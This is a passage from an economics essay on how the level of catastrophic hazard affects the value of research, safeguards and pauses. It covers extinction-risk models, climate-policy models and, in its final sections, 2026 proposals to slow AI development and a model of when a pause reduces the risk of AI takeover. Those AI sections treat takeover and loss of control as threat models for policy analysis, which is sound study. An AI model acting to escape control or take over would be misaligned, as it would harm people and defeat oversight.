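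| Hazard per year | Gain from removing half | Gain from removing nine-tenths | Gain from removing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.7 | 14.3 | 16.7 |
| 3% | 8.6 | 23.5 | 30.0 |
| 6% | 7.5 | 26.0 | 37.5 |
| 10% | 6.0 | 25.0 | 41.7 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 12.4 | 48.1 |

These gains apply to a breakthrough that arrives today. Greater danger can lower the value of a complete breakthrough only by making a catastrophe more likely before the work is finished, but it can lower the value of a partial one even without a delay. A delay further lowers the level of danger at which a partial breakthrough is most valuable. For a technology that halves the danger after 20 years of work, that level is about 1.5 percent a year.

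The result also changes the advice on research that can succeed at any moment. Greater danger always justified higher yearly spending when the breakthrough removed all of the hazard, but it can justify lower spending when the breakthrough removes only half. With the same research costs as before, the planner should then spend about 0.18 percent of u each year at a hazard of 3 percent and about 0.09 percent at 10 percent.

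Partial breakthroughs may still be worth more as a series than one at a time. If the hazard starts at 10 percent, the first halving of it adds 6.0 to the value of the world, the second 7.9 and the third 8.5. After that the gains shrink, because little danger is left to remove. In a very dangerous world, much of the value of a first halving may come from making the next one more worthwhile.

### Thorstad's argument about pessimism

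In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and a later version, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues more generally that people who think the risk of extinction is high have less reason to regard reducing it as overwhelmingly important. Many people who prioritize reducing it think the risk is high. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and the median estimate at a 2008 conference in Oxford was 19 percent for extinction alone.

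The argument uses a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, the chance of extinction in each century is p, and the planner does not discount. The future is then worth

W = v(1 − p) + v(1 − p)² + … = v(1 − p)/p.

Surviving the present century brings v for the century itself and then a future that is again worth W, which add up to v/p. Now suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by fp, so the action is worth

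fp × v/p = fv.

If the same risk returns every century, halving it for this century is worth the same whether the risk is large or small. Halving a 20 percent risk has a 10 percent chance of saving the world, but the saved world is worth only 5 centuries because the danger keeps returning. Halving a 2 percent risk has a 1 percent chance of saving the world, and the saved world is worth 50 centuries. Both are worth half a century. Removing all of this century's risk is worth at most one century, however great the risk is.

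Discounting changes this result slightly. For a planner who discounts the future, cutting one year's hazard by a fraction f is worth roughly fu × λ/(r + λ). This amount rises with the danger but never exceeds a fraction f of one year's value, so a temporary cut remains a modest benefit.

Under other assumptions, a higher risk reduces the action's value more. If the action removes a fixed number of percentage points, its value is inversely proportional to the risk, so removing one percentage point is worth ten times as much when the risk is 2 percent as when it is 20 percent. If later centuries are worth more than the present one, a high risk also makes the most valuable part of the future less likely to be reached. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 5 centuries at a risk of 2 percent but only half a century at 20 percent.

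### What a lasting breakthrough changes

Thorstad's cap of one century depends on the danger returning in full when the century ends, and a permanent breakthrough would prevent that. He acknowledges in a footnote that a breakthrough that ended all risk for ever would have infinite value in his undiscounted model, but says he knows of no proposed measure that could do this.

If it cuts the risk by a fraction f in every century, its value is

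(f/(1 − f)) × v/p,

which falls as the risk rises. At a risk of 20 percent a century, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth a little over half a century, and a permanent cut of nine-tenths is worth 45. This agrees with the peak at λ = r/√(1 − f). When r is zero the peak is at zero too, so any increase in danger lowers the value of a partial breakthrough for a planner who does not discount.

Thorstad considers one other way to escape the cap, which is that the present danger is temporary for reasons unconnected with the action. Suppose the risk stays at p for N centuries and then drops to a very low level, after which the future is worth V. If N is at least 1, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

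fv(1 − (1 − p)^N) + fp(1 − p)^(N−1) × V.

The first term is never more than fv. The second can be very large, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century during the dangerous period and 0.1 percent a century afterward. Cutting the risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, and 0.1 centuries if it lasts fifty.

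Under these conditions, pessimism about the present can strengthen the case for action. The factor p(1 − p)^(N−1) rises with p until p reaches 1/N, which is 50 percent a century for a danger that lasts two centuries. In that case, raising p from 2 to 20 percent makes the second term about eight times as large. Pessimism weakens the case for action only if it extends to the distant future or if the dangerous period is long.

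Thorstad replies that pessimists have not given a good reason to expect such a lasting fall in risk. They usually think the risk is high because new technology can be so destructive, and technology will presumably become more powerful. He considers the hope that humanity will grow wiser, but finds it vague. Settling other planets would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at about one in 10,000 per century, a tiny part of his estimate of total risk. Thorstad also doubts that economic growth will bring safety by itself.

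Safety research can also add to the danger. A technology that deflects asteroids from the Earth could also send one towards it, and Thorstad notes that some leading writers on extinction, including Ord, oppose developing it for that reason. A breakthrough that removes a hazard a and creates a new hazard c has a positive safety gain only if c is smaller than a.

His case has a large gap because he leaves out the possibility that advanced AI will end the dangerous period. Readers commenting on Riley Harris's summary of the paper object that this possibility is the main reason many people expect the danger to pass. One of them asks what could plausibly keep the risk at 10 percent a century for ever, once a civilisation has discovered every technology and built defences against the known dangers. Another answers that nobody has shown that AI would bring the risk close to zero. A model of this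 kind can't settle that factual disagreement.

The defence doesn't have to be conclusive, however. The planner might give only a 10 percent chance to the favourable case above, in which a cut of a tenth is worth 16 centuries, and otherwise expect the cut to be worth 0.1 centuries. The cut would still be worth 1.7 centuries on average, 17 times its value if the danger were certain to last.

A planner who discounts the future also needs much less than permanent safety. Suppose a breakthrough removes the whole hazard for M years, and the hazard then returns to its old level. At a discount rate r, the breakthrough delivers a share 1 − e^(−rM) of the gain from permanent safety. If the rate is 2 percent, a century of protection delivers 86 percent of that gain, so what happens in later centuries hardly matters. If the rate is 0.1 percent, it delivers less than 10 percent, and Thorstad's demand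 for a defence has much more force.

He disputes the claim that reducing extinction risk is astronomically more valuable than, say, fighting poverty, but he accepts that it may still be quite valuable. His argument is therefore a weak reason to cancel a project that would remove most of a specific danger for a hundred years at an ordinary price.

### Disasters that leave survivors

Martin and Pindyck (2014) find in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society should usually pay more to avert one catastrophe when others also threaten it. This looks like the opposite conclusion about background danger, but they consider a different kind of catastrophe. Each one permanently destroys a random fraction of everyone's consumption, and people live on and may suffer another.

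A background disaster makes people poorer, so the next disaster has less to destroy, but each remaining dollar matters more to them. How much more depends on η, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. When η is 2, halving everyone's consumption makes each dollar worth four times as much. A disaster that then destroys 10 percent of consumption takes half as many dollars as it would have before, but does twice as much harm. When η is 1, the two effects cancel, and when η is below 1, background disasters make averting the next one less valuable. Martin and Pindyck point to estimates of η between 2 and 5 in economics and finance.

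In one of their examples, η is 4 and a type of catastrophe that destroys a seventh of consumption on average has a hazard of 2 percent a year. If there is no other danger, their formula implies that society should permanently give up as much as 9 percent of its consumption to prevent it. Adding a second, equally severe type of catastrophe raises that figure to 13 percent if the second type's hazard is also 2 percent a year, and to 31 percent if it is 5 percent. In effect, this background danger lowers the planner's discount rate from 8 percent to 6 percent in the first case and 3 percent in the second, whereas a fatal background danger raises it.

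Defences against such disasters therefore become substitutes. In the example with two equally frequent types of disaster, society would pay 13 percent of consumption to prevent either one alone but only 21 percent to prevent both. With two fatal hazards of 1 percent a year each, by contrast, removing either alone adds 8.3 to the value of the world and removing both adds 25.

The cost of prevention strengthens this effect, because paying to prevent one disaster leaves people poorer and less able to pay to prevent the next. Martin and Pindyck apply their method to rough figures for seven threats, including a severe pandemic, nuclear terrorism and floods. Preventing any one of them alone would be worth the cost. Yet with η at 2, society should prevent only five, leaving out climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With η at 4, it should prevent only four, including climate catastrophe but leaving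 out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. These lists are illustrations, since some of the probabilities behind them are little more than guesses, but they show that a planner can't choose among large survivable disasters by comparing each one's cost and benefit separately.

A disaster can kill many people without being fatal in the sense that matters here. Martin and Pindyck estimate that society should pay as much to avoid the death of a given fraction of the population as to avoid a fall in consumption at least five times as large. In their later work on pandemics, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2019), they find that the risk of a pandemic still makes people willing to pay more to protect their consumption, because the survivors are poorer and value what they have left more highly.

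So a background danger that would kill everyone lowers the value of protective research against any other danger, survivable or not, because the research is less likely to help. A background danger that people would survive raises the value of research against other survivable disasters if η is above 1. It generally lowers the value of research against extinction, because the world the research saves will be poorer while the planner still pays for the work at today's level of wealth. Nuclear war could be either kind of danger. A planner deciding whether to fund research on drought-resistant crops should count the risk of nuclear war against the project if the war would kill everyone, and in its favour if hundreds of millions of hungry people would survive.

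## What do climate models with both a breakthrough and a tipping point find?

Climate change is the closest match to the planner's problem that economists have modelled in detail, although a climate disaster would probably leave survivors. In the earlier models of fisheries and pollution, a manager could lower the risk of collapse only by fishing or polluting less. Several climate models add research, so the planner chooses both how much fossil fuel to burn and how much research to do. Burning more fuel makes an abrupt disaster more likely or more harmful, and doing more research raises the chance of a technology, such as cheap nuclear fusion, that would make fossil fuel unnecessary.

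However, clean energy is only a partial breakthrough. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so a world that stops emitting still faces whatever danger its past emissions have created.

### Research that rises while nothing happens

*Competing Stochastic Thresholds* (Lorentzen, Strøm and Vislie, 2024) describes the move to clean energy as a race between "the good" and "the ugly". In its model, the world economy runs on fossil fuel. Accumulating greenhouse gases affect the chance of crossing a climate threshold, or tipping point, with severe consequences, while accumulating knowledge affects the chance of crossing a technological threshold and gaining a clean substitute for fossil fuel. Nobody knows where either threshold lies. A planner divides output between consumption and research, and keeps revising the plan because every year without either event changes the odds of both.

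Until either a breakthrough or a climate disaster happens, the planner should value knowledge more and more. During this time, research investment never falls and consumption never rises. The best carbon tax, even on today's emissions, depends on the hazard rate of the disaster, adjusted for the odds of a breakthrough.

This result describes how research changes over time in one world. It does not show whether a more dangerous world should do more research than a safer one at the same date.

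Grossman and Shapiro's project, which needs a known amount of progress, shows why the two comparisons differ. Suppose making twice as much progress in a year costs four times as much. If the planner has to finish in 20 years and discounts at 2 percent, research spending on the cheapest schedule grows by about 6 percent a year at a hazard of 1 percent, and by about 27 percent a year at a hazard of 10 percent. Spending rises every year in both worlds, but in the more dangerous one it starts at about a ninth of the level in the safer one, catches up only after 12 years and ends nearly four times as high.

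### Knowledge that helps after the disaster

*Creative Destruction vs Destructive Destruction* (Mavi, 2024) compares different levels of danger and finds that a higher probability of catastrophe can increase research if the loss is large enough. The model describes a market economy with no planner to direct research. Firms do research to win patents, and each successful innovation replaces an older machine with a more productive, less polluting one. Innovation also makes the economy richer, and Mavi assumes that rich economies withstand disasters better than poor ones.

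A more likely catastrophe then has two opposing effects. It makes people more impatient, as Growiec and Prettner also describe, which raises the interest rate, lowers the value of a patent and draws workers out of research. Mavi calls this the discount effect. But a more likely catastrophe also makes knowledge that reduces the damage more useful, which raises the value of a patent. Mavi calls this the adaptation effect, and it outweighs the discount effect when the damage from the catastrophe exceeds a certain threshold.

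Simple arithmetic shows why there is a threshold. Suppose a piece of knowledge yields a benefit y each year until the disaster, and is worth s from the moment the disaster strikes, counting the harm it prevents. With a constant hazard λ, it is worth

(y + λs)/(r + λ)

today. This value rises with λ only if s is greater than y/r, which is what the knowledge would be worth if the disaster could never happen. Danger therefore encourages this kind of research only if the knowledge is more valuable in a damaged world than in a permanently safe one. With y at 1 and r at 2 percent, the threshold for s is 50. If s is 100, raising the hazard from 1 to 10 percent a year raises the value of the knowledge from 67 to 92. If s is 20, the same change lowers it from 40 to 25.

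If the disaster kills everyone, s is zero and danger always reduces the incentive to do the research. Mavi's condition requires the risk of what the paper calls a doomsday scenario, but knowledge still reduces the damage from that event, so the loss is not total in the sense used in most of the earlier calculations.

Research in Mavi's model can also add to pollution. Cleaner machines emit less for each unit of output, but innovation makes the economy grow, so total pollution may rise. A planner therefore can't assume that all innovation will lower the danger.

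### Damage that the breakthrough can still prevent

In *Non-Cooperative and Cooperative Climate Policies with Anticipated Breakthrough Technology* (Jaakkola and van der Ploeg, 2017), the only sudden event is a breakthrough that makes renewable energy cheaper. Climate damage grows smoothly with the amount of carbon in the atmosphere, with no sudden disasters. The yearly chance of a breakthrough, h(B), rises with the stock of research knowledge, B.

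In the version without adjustment costs, the planner can change this stock at once, and the best stock satisfies

h′(B)(V1 − V0 − B) = r + d + h(B).

The left side is the benefit of one more unit of knowledge, which raises the yearly chance of a breakthrough by h′(B). V0 is the world's value before the breakthrough, not counting the stock of knowledge, and V1 is its value afterward. The planner subtracts B because the old research has no use after it succeeds. The right side is the yearly loss from holding that unit of knowledge. It includes the discount rate r, the rate d at which knowledge decays, and the chance that a breakthrough makes the knowledge obsolete.

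Adding a fatal catastrophe would change both sides of this equation. The hazard rate λ would be added to the costs on the right, because a catastrophe would destroy the knowledge too. If the breakthrough offered protection, V1 − V0 on the left would grow. Which change matters more depends on the numbers, as it does for a project with a fixed lead time.

Even without a catastrophe, Jaakkola and van der Ploeg find that a worse climate does not always justify more research. If each extra ton of carbon does more harm than the last, the best stock of research rises as carbon builds up. If every ton does the same harm, the best stock stays constant however hot the world becomes. They prove this when the chance of a breakthrough also rises linearly with knowledge and there are no adjustment costs. Clean energy prevents future emissions but does not remove carbon already in the air, so when every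 ton does the same harm, preventing one is worth as much in a cool world as in a hot one.

Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *The Geoengineering Put*, similarly distinguish between two breakthroughs, cheap clean energy and cheap removal of carbon from the atmosphere. They consider a future in which some country cools the planet by reflecting sunlight. This solar geoengineering hides the warming effect of carbon without removing the carbon, so temperatures would jump if it suddenly stopped. In their main calibration, it has a 0.5 percent chance of stopping each year, or about 22 percent over 50 years. A stop permanently lowers productivity by an amount that grows with the hidden warming and reaches 12.5 percent when the air contains 800 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 427 at the start.

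If the cooling could never fail, it would lower the price of carbon and discourage research into both technologies. The risk of failure partly restores the incentive, but mainly for carbon removal, because only removal reduces the amount of warming that the cooling hides. Even so, removal research stays below its level without geoengineering until carbon dioxide reaches 706 parts per million. Innovators in this model earn only market profits, so the delay shows how slowly private research may respond to a growing danger, whereas a planner could pay for the research much earlier.

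### Countries that wait for each other

So far the planner has acted for the whole world, but many countries would have to pay for a climate breakthrough. Jaakkola and van der Ploeg find that countries acting separately face a double free-rider problem. A country that taxes carbon or pays for research bears the cost itself but shares the benefit with every other country. Each country therefore sets its carbon tax too low and spends too little on research, so the world warms more and the breakthrough comes later.

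The shortfall can be very large. In the earlier example of research that can succeed at any moment, cutting spending to a quarter halved the yearly chance of success. If ten equal countries in that example each counted only their own tenth of the benefit, together they would spend about 1 percent of what they would spend if they decided jointly, and their yearly chance of a breakthrough would be about a tenth as high.

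Countries also have a strategic reason to do too little. If one of them pollutes more and researches less now, the others will face a worse situation later and may make up some of the difference. In the numerical version of the model, Jaakkola and van der Ploeg find that this incentive can be very strong. Firms in a patent race may do the opposite and spend too much in order to win a monopoly. Nobody has that motive here, because the breakthrough spreads to every country as soon as it happens. (Rival developers who each want the technology first are a different case.)

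If countries cooperate on research but not on carbon taxes, they can together do more research than would be best under full cooperation. This happens when the breakthrough would reduce fossil fuel use most if fossil fuel is cheap. High research spending may then be a response to weak climate policy elsewhere, so it is poor evidence that a government thinks the danger is great.

Palokangas (2025), however, concludes in *Optimal Green Shift, R&D-Generated Growth, and the Risk of Environmental Disaster* that a government should neither tax nor subsidise research if it taxes carbon energy correctly, because the market then supplies the right amount of research. The correct tax includes an extra precautionary charge until the disaster happens. In this model, pollution raises the probability of a single disaster that permanently lowers welfare, and firms do research to make both clean and polluting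 production more efficient. The model has a single government, so it leaves out free-riding between countries. Lorentzen and colleagues conclude that their policy would require a global organisation with the power to enforce a tax on emissions and to subsidise knowledge.

### A planner who distrusts the odds

Nobody can estimate the chance of a fusion breakthrough or an abrupt climate disaster with much confidence. Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, study a planner who takes this seriously. The planner continually chooses how much to invest in ordinary capital, how much carbon to emit and how much to spend on research. (The economist Lars Peter Hansen, whose earlier work supplies much of the method, is one of the team.)

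Two random events can change the planner's situation. One is a technological discovery that would allow production without any carbon emissions. Its yearly chance starts at about 1.2 percent and is proportional to the stock of knowledge. The other occurs somewhere between 1.5 and 2.5 degrees of warming, when the planner learns which of 20 equally likely curves describes the damage from further warming. This resembles a tipping point because the outlook can suddenly become much worse, although the news itself causes no damage.

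The planner's distrust of the probabilities is separate from the danger. Barnett and colleagues model this distrust as an imaginary opponent who makes the probabilities less favourable but incurs a penalty for changing them. A parameter ξ sets the size of the penalty, so a smaller ξ means greater distrust. The table gives research spending as a share of output.

| Distrust of the probabilities | At the start | Just before the news (median) | Just after the news (10th percentile) | Just after the news (90th percentile) |
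|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63% | 1.57% | 0.61% | 3.34% |
| Moderate (ξ = 0.1) | 1.44% | 3.11% | 0.56% | 6.55% |
| Strong (ξ = 0.05) | 3.34% | 5.91% | 0.37% | 9.52% |

In the top row, research rises over time while nothing happens, as it does for Lorentzen and colleagues. The planner then learns whether further warming is fairly harmless or will do severe damage, and cuts research in the first case and raises it in the second. Greater danger raises research in this comparison, but the danger is a loss of income. The world is certain to survive until the discovery, so the research cannot come too late to be useful.

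The underlying danger is the same in all three rows, and only the planner's distrust changes. Most of the increase in research comes from distrust of the technology. Research starts at 2.23 percent of output if the planner strongly distrusts only the chance of a discovery, and at 0.71 percent if the planner distrusts only the estimates of climate damage. *A Deep Learning Analysis of Climate Change, Innovation, and Uncertainty* (2023), which uses an earlier model with separate clean and dirty capital, also finds that the planner's concern about uncertainty centres on the technological discovery.

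It seems odd that a planner should spend more on research after becoming less confident that it will work. Let Δ be the gain from the discovery. The cautious planner acts as if the chance of success were lower by a factor of e^(−Δ/ξ). After allowing for the penalty, the planner values each unit of probability of success at

ξ(1 − e^(−Δ/ξ))

instead of Δ. If Δ is 5, this comes to 3.9 when ξ is 10 and 3.2 when ξ is 5, so distrust by itself makes research less attractive. But distrust also lowers the value of the world before the discovery, because that world still faces all the uncertainty about the climate. The gain from escaping it therefore grows. If Δ rises to 10 as ξ falls to 5, the planner's figure becomes 4.3, and research is worth more than it was at the start.

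This figure can't exceed ξ, however large Δ becomes, so very strong distrust eventually reduces research. Barnett and colleagues show this in a version of the model that leaves out the news about damage. A planner with no distrust spends 0.75 percent of output on research. Spending rises to 2.88 percent when ξ is 0.01, then falls to 1.55 percent when distrust is stronger still, with ξ at 0.007, though that is about twice what the planner with no distrust spends.

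These percentages depend heavily on the other inputs. Barnett and colleagues assume that ending emissions with present technology would cost half of output. If it costs a tenth, as in models by the economist William Nordhaus, research starts at 0.31 percent without distrust and 0.64 percent with strong distrust. Raising the discount rate from 1 to 2 percent roughly halves the value of extra knowledge. Adding a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction from an unrelated cause should have the same effect, because a constant risk of extinction adds to the discount rate. Barnett and colleagues deliberately leave out such risks, although they accept that comparing several catastrophes would be useful.

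### What the models have in common

| Model | What research does | Whether it takes time | What the disaster leaves behind | Whether research rises with danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorentzen and colleagues | Builds knowledge that may yield a clean substitute for fossil fuel | Knowledge builds up, and success comes at an unknown point | Severe climate damage | It never falls over time while neither event has happened |
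| Mavi | Raises productivity, cuts pollution per machine and softens the disaster | Benefits build up with each innovation | A loss that is smaller if the economy has more knowledge | Yes, if the loss is large enough |
| Jaakkola and van der Ploeg | Raises the yearly chance of cheap clean energy | Success can come at any moment | No sudden disaster, only gradual damage | Yes, if each ton of carbon does more harm than the last |
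| Barnett and colleagues | Raises the yearly chance of production without emissions | Success can come at any moment, but knowledge builds up slowly | An intact economy that knows how harmful warming will be | Yes, after bad news about damage |
| Hartzmark and Shue | Raises the yearly chance of clean energy or carbon removal | Success can come at any moment | A hotter and permanently less productive economy | Partly, and mostly for carbon removal |

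Some of these results follow from the assumptions by algebra: the rising path in Lorentzen and colleagues, Mavi's threshold, the constant research stock in Jaakkola and van der Ploeg, and Palokangas's rule against subsidies. They hold for any numbers that fit the assumptions, but they leave important facts open, such as whether a real economy is above or below Mavi's threshold.

Barnett and colleagues' results and Hartzmark and Shue's figure of 706 parts per million both come from computer solutions with particular inputs. When Barnett and colleagues tried many other values for the productivity of research, the discount rate and the cost of cutting emissions, the amount of research changed a great deal, but moderate distrust still raised it. The direction of their result is therefore more credible than any of the percentages, which they describe as illustrations.

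None of the models includes a fixed number of years before research can succeed, so none covers the case in which the risk of catastrophe most discourages research. Most also assume that people survive the catastrophe. A planner who applied their conclusions to a fatal catastrophe would probably overestimate the value of slow research.

Research that adds lasting knowledge can still lose value as the danger grows, even when success can come at any moment, because much of its benefit lies in later years that the world may not reach. Suppose the catastrophe is fatal, the breakthrough would remove the danger completely, and extra knowledge permanently adds a little to the yearly chance of success, h. The value of that knowledge is then proportional to λ/(r + λ + h)², where λ is the yearly chance of catastrophe and r is the discount rate. This value peaks when λ equals r + h, which would be 2.2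 percent a year with the 1 percent discount rate and 1.2 percent starting chance of success that Barnett and colleagues use. Above that level, greater danger makes lasting knowledge less valuable and gives the planner more reason to pay for work that could succeed this year.

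## Should the planner pay for research or buy time first?

Research may finish too late to prevent a catastrophe, a risk that doesn't apply to a safeguard such as stricter rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The two compete for the same money, and each changes the other's value. A safeguard gives research more time to finish but also leaves less danger for the research to remove.

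### A safeguard that lasts

Suppose a safeguard permanently halves the hazard, and a 20-year research project would remove the rest. To value the research with the safeguard in place, the planner puts the halved hazard into the earlier formula for a project with a fixed lead time.

| Hazard per year, before and after the safeguard | Chance of surviving 20 years | Safety gain from the research | Value of the research today |
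|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, then 5% | 14%, then 37% | 41.7, then 35.7 | 3.8, then 8.8 |
| 2%, then 1% | 67%, then 82% | 25.0, then 16.7 | 11.2, then 9.1 |

In the more dangerous world, the safeguard more than doubles the value of the research. The world becomes 2.7 times as likely to last until the project finishes, and the safety gain falls by only a seventh. In the safer world, the safeguard lowers the research's value, because the chance of lasting that long rises by about a fifth while the safety gain falls by a third.

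The value of a 20-year project peaks when the hazard is 2.3 percent a year. A small cut in the hazard makes the research more valuable if the hazard is above that level and less valuable if it is below. A large cut can take the hazard past the peak, so the planner has to compare the research's value before and after the cut. Starting from 10 percent, a safeguard would have to bring the hazard below about 0.3 percent to make the research worth less than it was at the start.

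Economists call two goods complements if having one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. At a hazard of 10 percent, the safeguard and the research are complements. The safeguard alone adds 6.0 to the value of the world and the research alone adds 3.8, but together they add 14.8. If each required giving up 6.5 years of u, they would be worthwhile only together.

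At a hazard of 2 percent, the safeguard and the research are substitutes. The safeguard alone adds 8.3 and the research alone adds 11.2, but together they add only 17.5. If each costs 7, both look worthwhile when the planner judges them separately. Once the planner funds the research, however, the safeguard adds only 6.2, which is less than its price, so the planner should leave it out.

### Time bought only until the breakthrough

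Many safeguards can't last. People will put up with a lockdown for months but not for decades, and a treaty may hold only as long as the governments that signed it. Suppose the safeguard halves the hazard for 20 years and then lapses. Without the breakthrough, the old danger would return in year 20, so the research still earns the full safety gain. Only the chance of surviving until then changes. If λ′ is the reduced hazard, the research is worth

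e^(−(r+λ′)T) · uλ / (r(r + λ)).

The research is always worth more with the safeguard than without it, by a factor of e^((λ−λ′)T). Halving a 10 percent annual hazard for 20 years raises the project's value from 3.8 to 10.3, and halving a 2 percent hazard raises it from 11.2 to 13.7.

If the research is certain to succeed in year 20, the world is equally safe with the temporary safeguard and the lasting one, because neither is needed after that date. Without the research, a lasting safeguard would keep providing some of the protection expected from the breakthrough, whereas a temporary one would only postpone the need for it. At a hazard of 10 percent, halving the danger for 20 years is worth 4.5 by itself and 14.8 if the planner also pays for the research. Cutting research because a temporary measure has made the world safer would therefore lose most of the benefit.

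### Which to start first

Suppose the planner can afford to start only one of the two now and the other in five years, and that the safeguard will last. If the safeguard comes first, the breakthrough arrives in year 25, and the world faces the reduced hazard until then. If the research comes first, the world faces the full hazard for 5 years and the reduced hazard for the next 15. The cumulative hazards are

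25λ′ and 5λ + 15λ′.

The first sum is smaller when λ′ is less than half of λ. A planner who cares only about reaching the breakthrough alive should therefore start with the safeguard if it removes more than half of the hazard, and with the research otherwise. Neither the size of the hazard nor the length of the project affects this rule.

A planner who also values the years before the breakthrough should favour the safeguard somewhat more, because starting with it moves risk from early years to later ones. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the safeguard should come first if it removes more than about a third of the hazard when the hazard is 10 percent, or about two-fifths when it is 2 percent.

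The rule assumes the research does start five years later. If the safeguard takes the whole budget indefinitely, the research never starts and the remaining danger persists.

### The 2026 proposals to slow AI development

A pause in AI development is an attempt to buy time. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project responded in August with four options for the United States alone:

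- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research with published results;
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research;
- a limit on each company's risk, as judged by outside assessors.

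It considers the risk limit the best of these if governments can run it competently, and sees the pause as a stopgap. A country that slows down alone can't do so for long. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if US companies stopped. In its worked example, using this time well under a risk limit would lower the chance of an AI takeover from 75 percent to around 40 percent.

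Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) also calls for slower progress. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down. He writes that a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because nobody could explain what they would do with the extra time. The models of that period were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks researchers can learn much from today's models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

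In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published two months later, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes laws that would limit how fast AI systems can help build their successors. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), one possible rule is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model for that purpose. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

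In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project that a year or two would probably not be enough. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years, and that buying that much time would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek one.

Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about China, but also about how much safety a year of research can buy.

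### A test for a pause

Gan builds that quantity into a model of AI development. The model runs from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at almost everything. The starting point is roughly when the AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should start. As safety research builds up knowledge, all later hazard falls in the same proportion. A pause stops the step risk but not the state risk.

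Whether a pause lowers total risk depends on three quantities. The first, m, is the knowledge gained in a month of the pause, scaled so that a small m removes about a fraction m of all later hazard. The second, A, is the cumulative hazard ahead if development continues without a pause. The third, w, is the monthly state hazard of the current models.

A pause of one month exposes the world to about w of extra hazard. It also yields knowledge that removes a fraction m of the hazard ahead, which saves mA. The pause therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe when

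mA > w.

In a longer pause, the growing stock of knowledge also makes the current models safer. Over δ months, the extra exposure adds up to w(1 − e^(−mδ))/m, and the hazard ahead falls from A to Ae^(−mδ). Subtracting the exposure from the saving gives

net hazard saved = (mA − w) × (1 − e^(−mδ))/m.

The last factor is always positive and grows with δ. The length of the pause therefore affects how much hazard the pause avoids or adds, but not whether the pause helps.

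This result assumes that development afterwards follows the same path it would have taken anyway, with the same pace and the same share of safety research at each level of capability. The assumption would be false if a company rushed to make up for lost time.

The test also shows which kind of danger favours a pause. If AI turns out to be twice as dangerous at every stage, both A and w double. A short pause then saves twice as much hazard, but the planner's decision about whether to pause stays the same. Bad news about future models strengthens the case for pausing, and bad news about the models already in use weakens it. (If the current models are the problem, the remedy is to withdraw them, which would lower w.)

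### Danger from outside AI

Gan credits an earlier form of the condition to Damon Binder (2021) and a more recent one to Bostrom's work on timing. Binder's planner decides only when to switch on a superintelligent system. If the system fails, humanity goes extinct, and if it works, it ends every other danger. Waiting makes failure less likely but leaves the world exposed to a background hazard b, for example from nuclear war.

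Let q be the chance that the system fails if the planner switches it on today, and suppose that this chance falls by a fraction ρ each year. A year's wait raises the chance of success by about ρq. It also costs about b(1 − q), the chance that some other catastrophe strikes during the year and prevents a success. The planner should wait as long as the gain is larger, which means until q has fallen to

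b/(b + ρ).

If safety work cuts the chance of failure by 10 percent a year and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the planner should wait to go ahead until the chance of failure is about 1 percent. If the background hazard is 1 percent a year, the planner should go ahead when the chance of failure is about 9 percent. A higher background hazard, which safety work can't reduce, is therefore a reason to spend less time on safety work, much as it lowered the value of a 20-year project.

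Gan's model leaves out such dangers. Adding an outside hazard of b per month that lasts until AI development is safely complete would change the test to mA > w + b.

### What a year's pause would achieve

Gan's main scenario uses the AI Futures Project's example of 18 months of development at full speed with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Gan assumes that the lower risk of 40 percent results from a 12-month pause at the start, with no change in the share of computing power that goes to safety research, and chooses m to fit. This gives an m of 0.086, so a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Because the fall from 75 to 40 percent is an input to the model, the result is not evidence that a real pause would achieve it.

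At the start of the scenario, A is 1.386, and w is only 0.0024 because the first models are fairly safe. The benefit of a month's pause, mA, is about 50 times the harm it does, so an immediate pause would lower the risk even if safety research were far less productive than Gan assumes.

How much a pause lowers the risk is much less certain. If the full-speed risk is held at 75 percent and research is half as productive as in the main scenario, the formula gives a risk of 57 percent after a 12-month pause. If research is a tenth as productive, the risk is 72 percent, only 3 percentage points below the full-speed risk.

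Pausing helps less as development proceeds. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, when capability rises fastest. By about month 16, a pause adds more risk than it removes, because the models in use are very dangerous and little of the hazard remains.

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, wants most of the extra time to come late, when haste is riskier and more capable AI can help with safety research. Gan tests a version of this idea for a 12-month pause in which the company moves its computing power from capabilities to safety research. If research becomes three times as productive by the end of development, the best time to pause is still the start. If half of what researchers learn early on is useless for the final models, the best time is month 2. If both are true, the best time is month 9, but waiting until then lowers the risk only from 30 to 27 percent, so on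 these figures pausing somewhat too early adds little risk.

### When a pause teaches nothing

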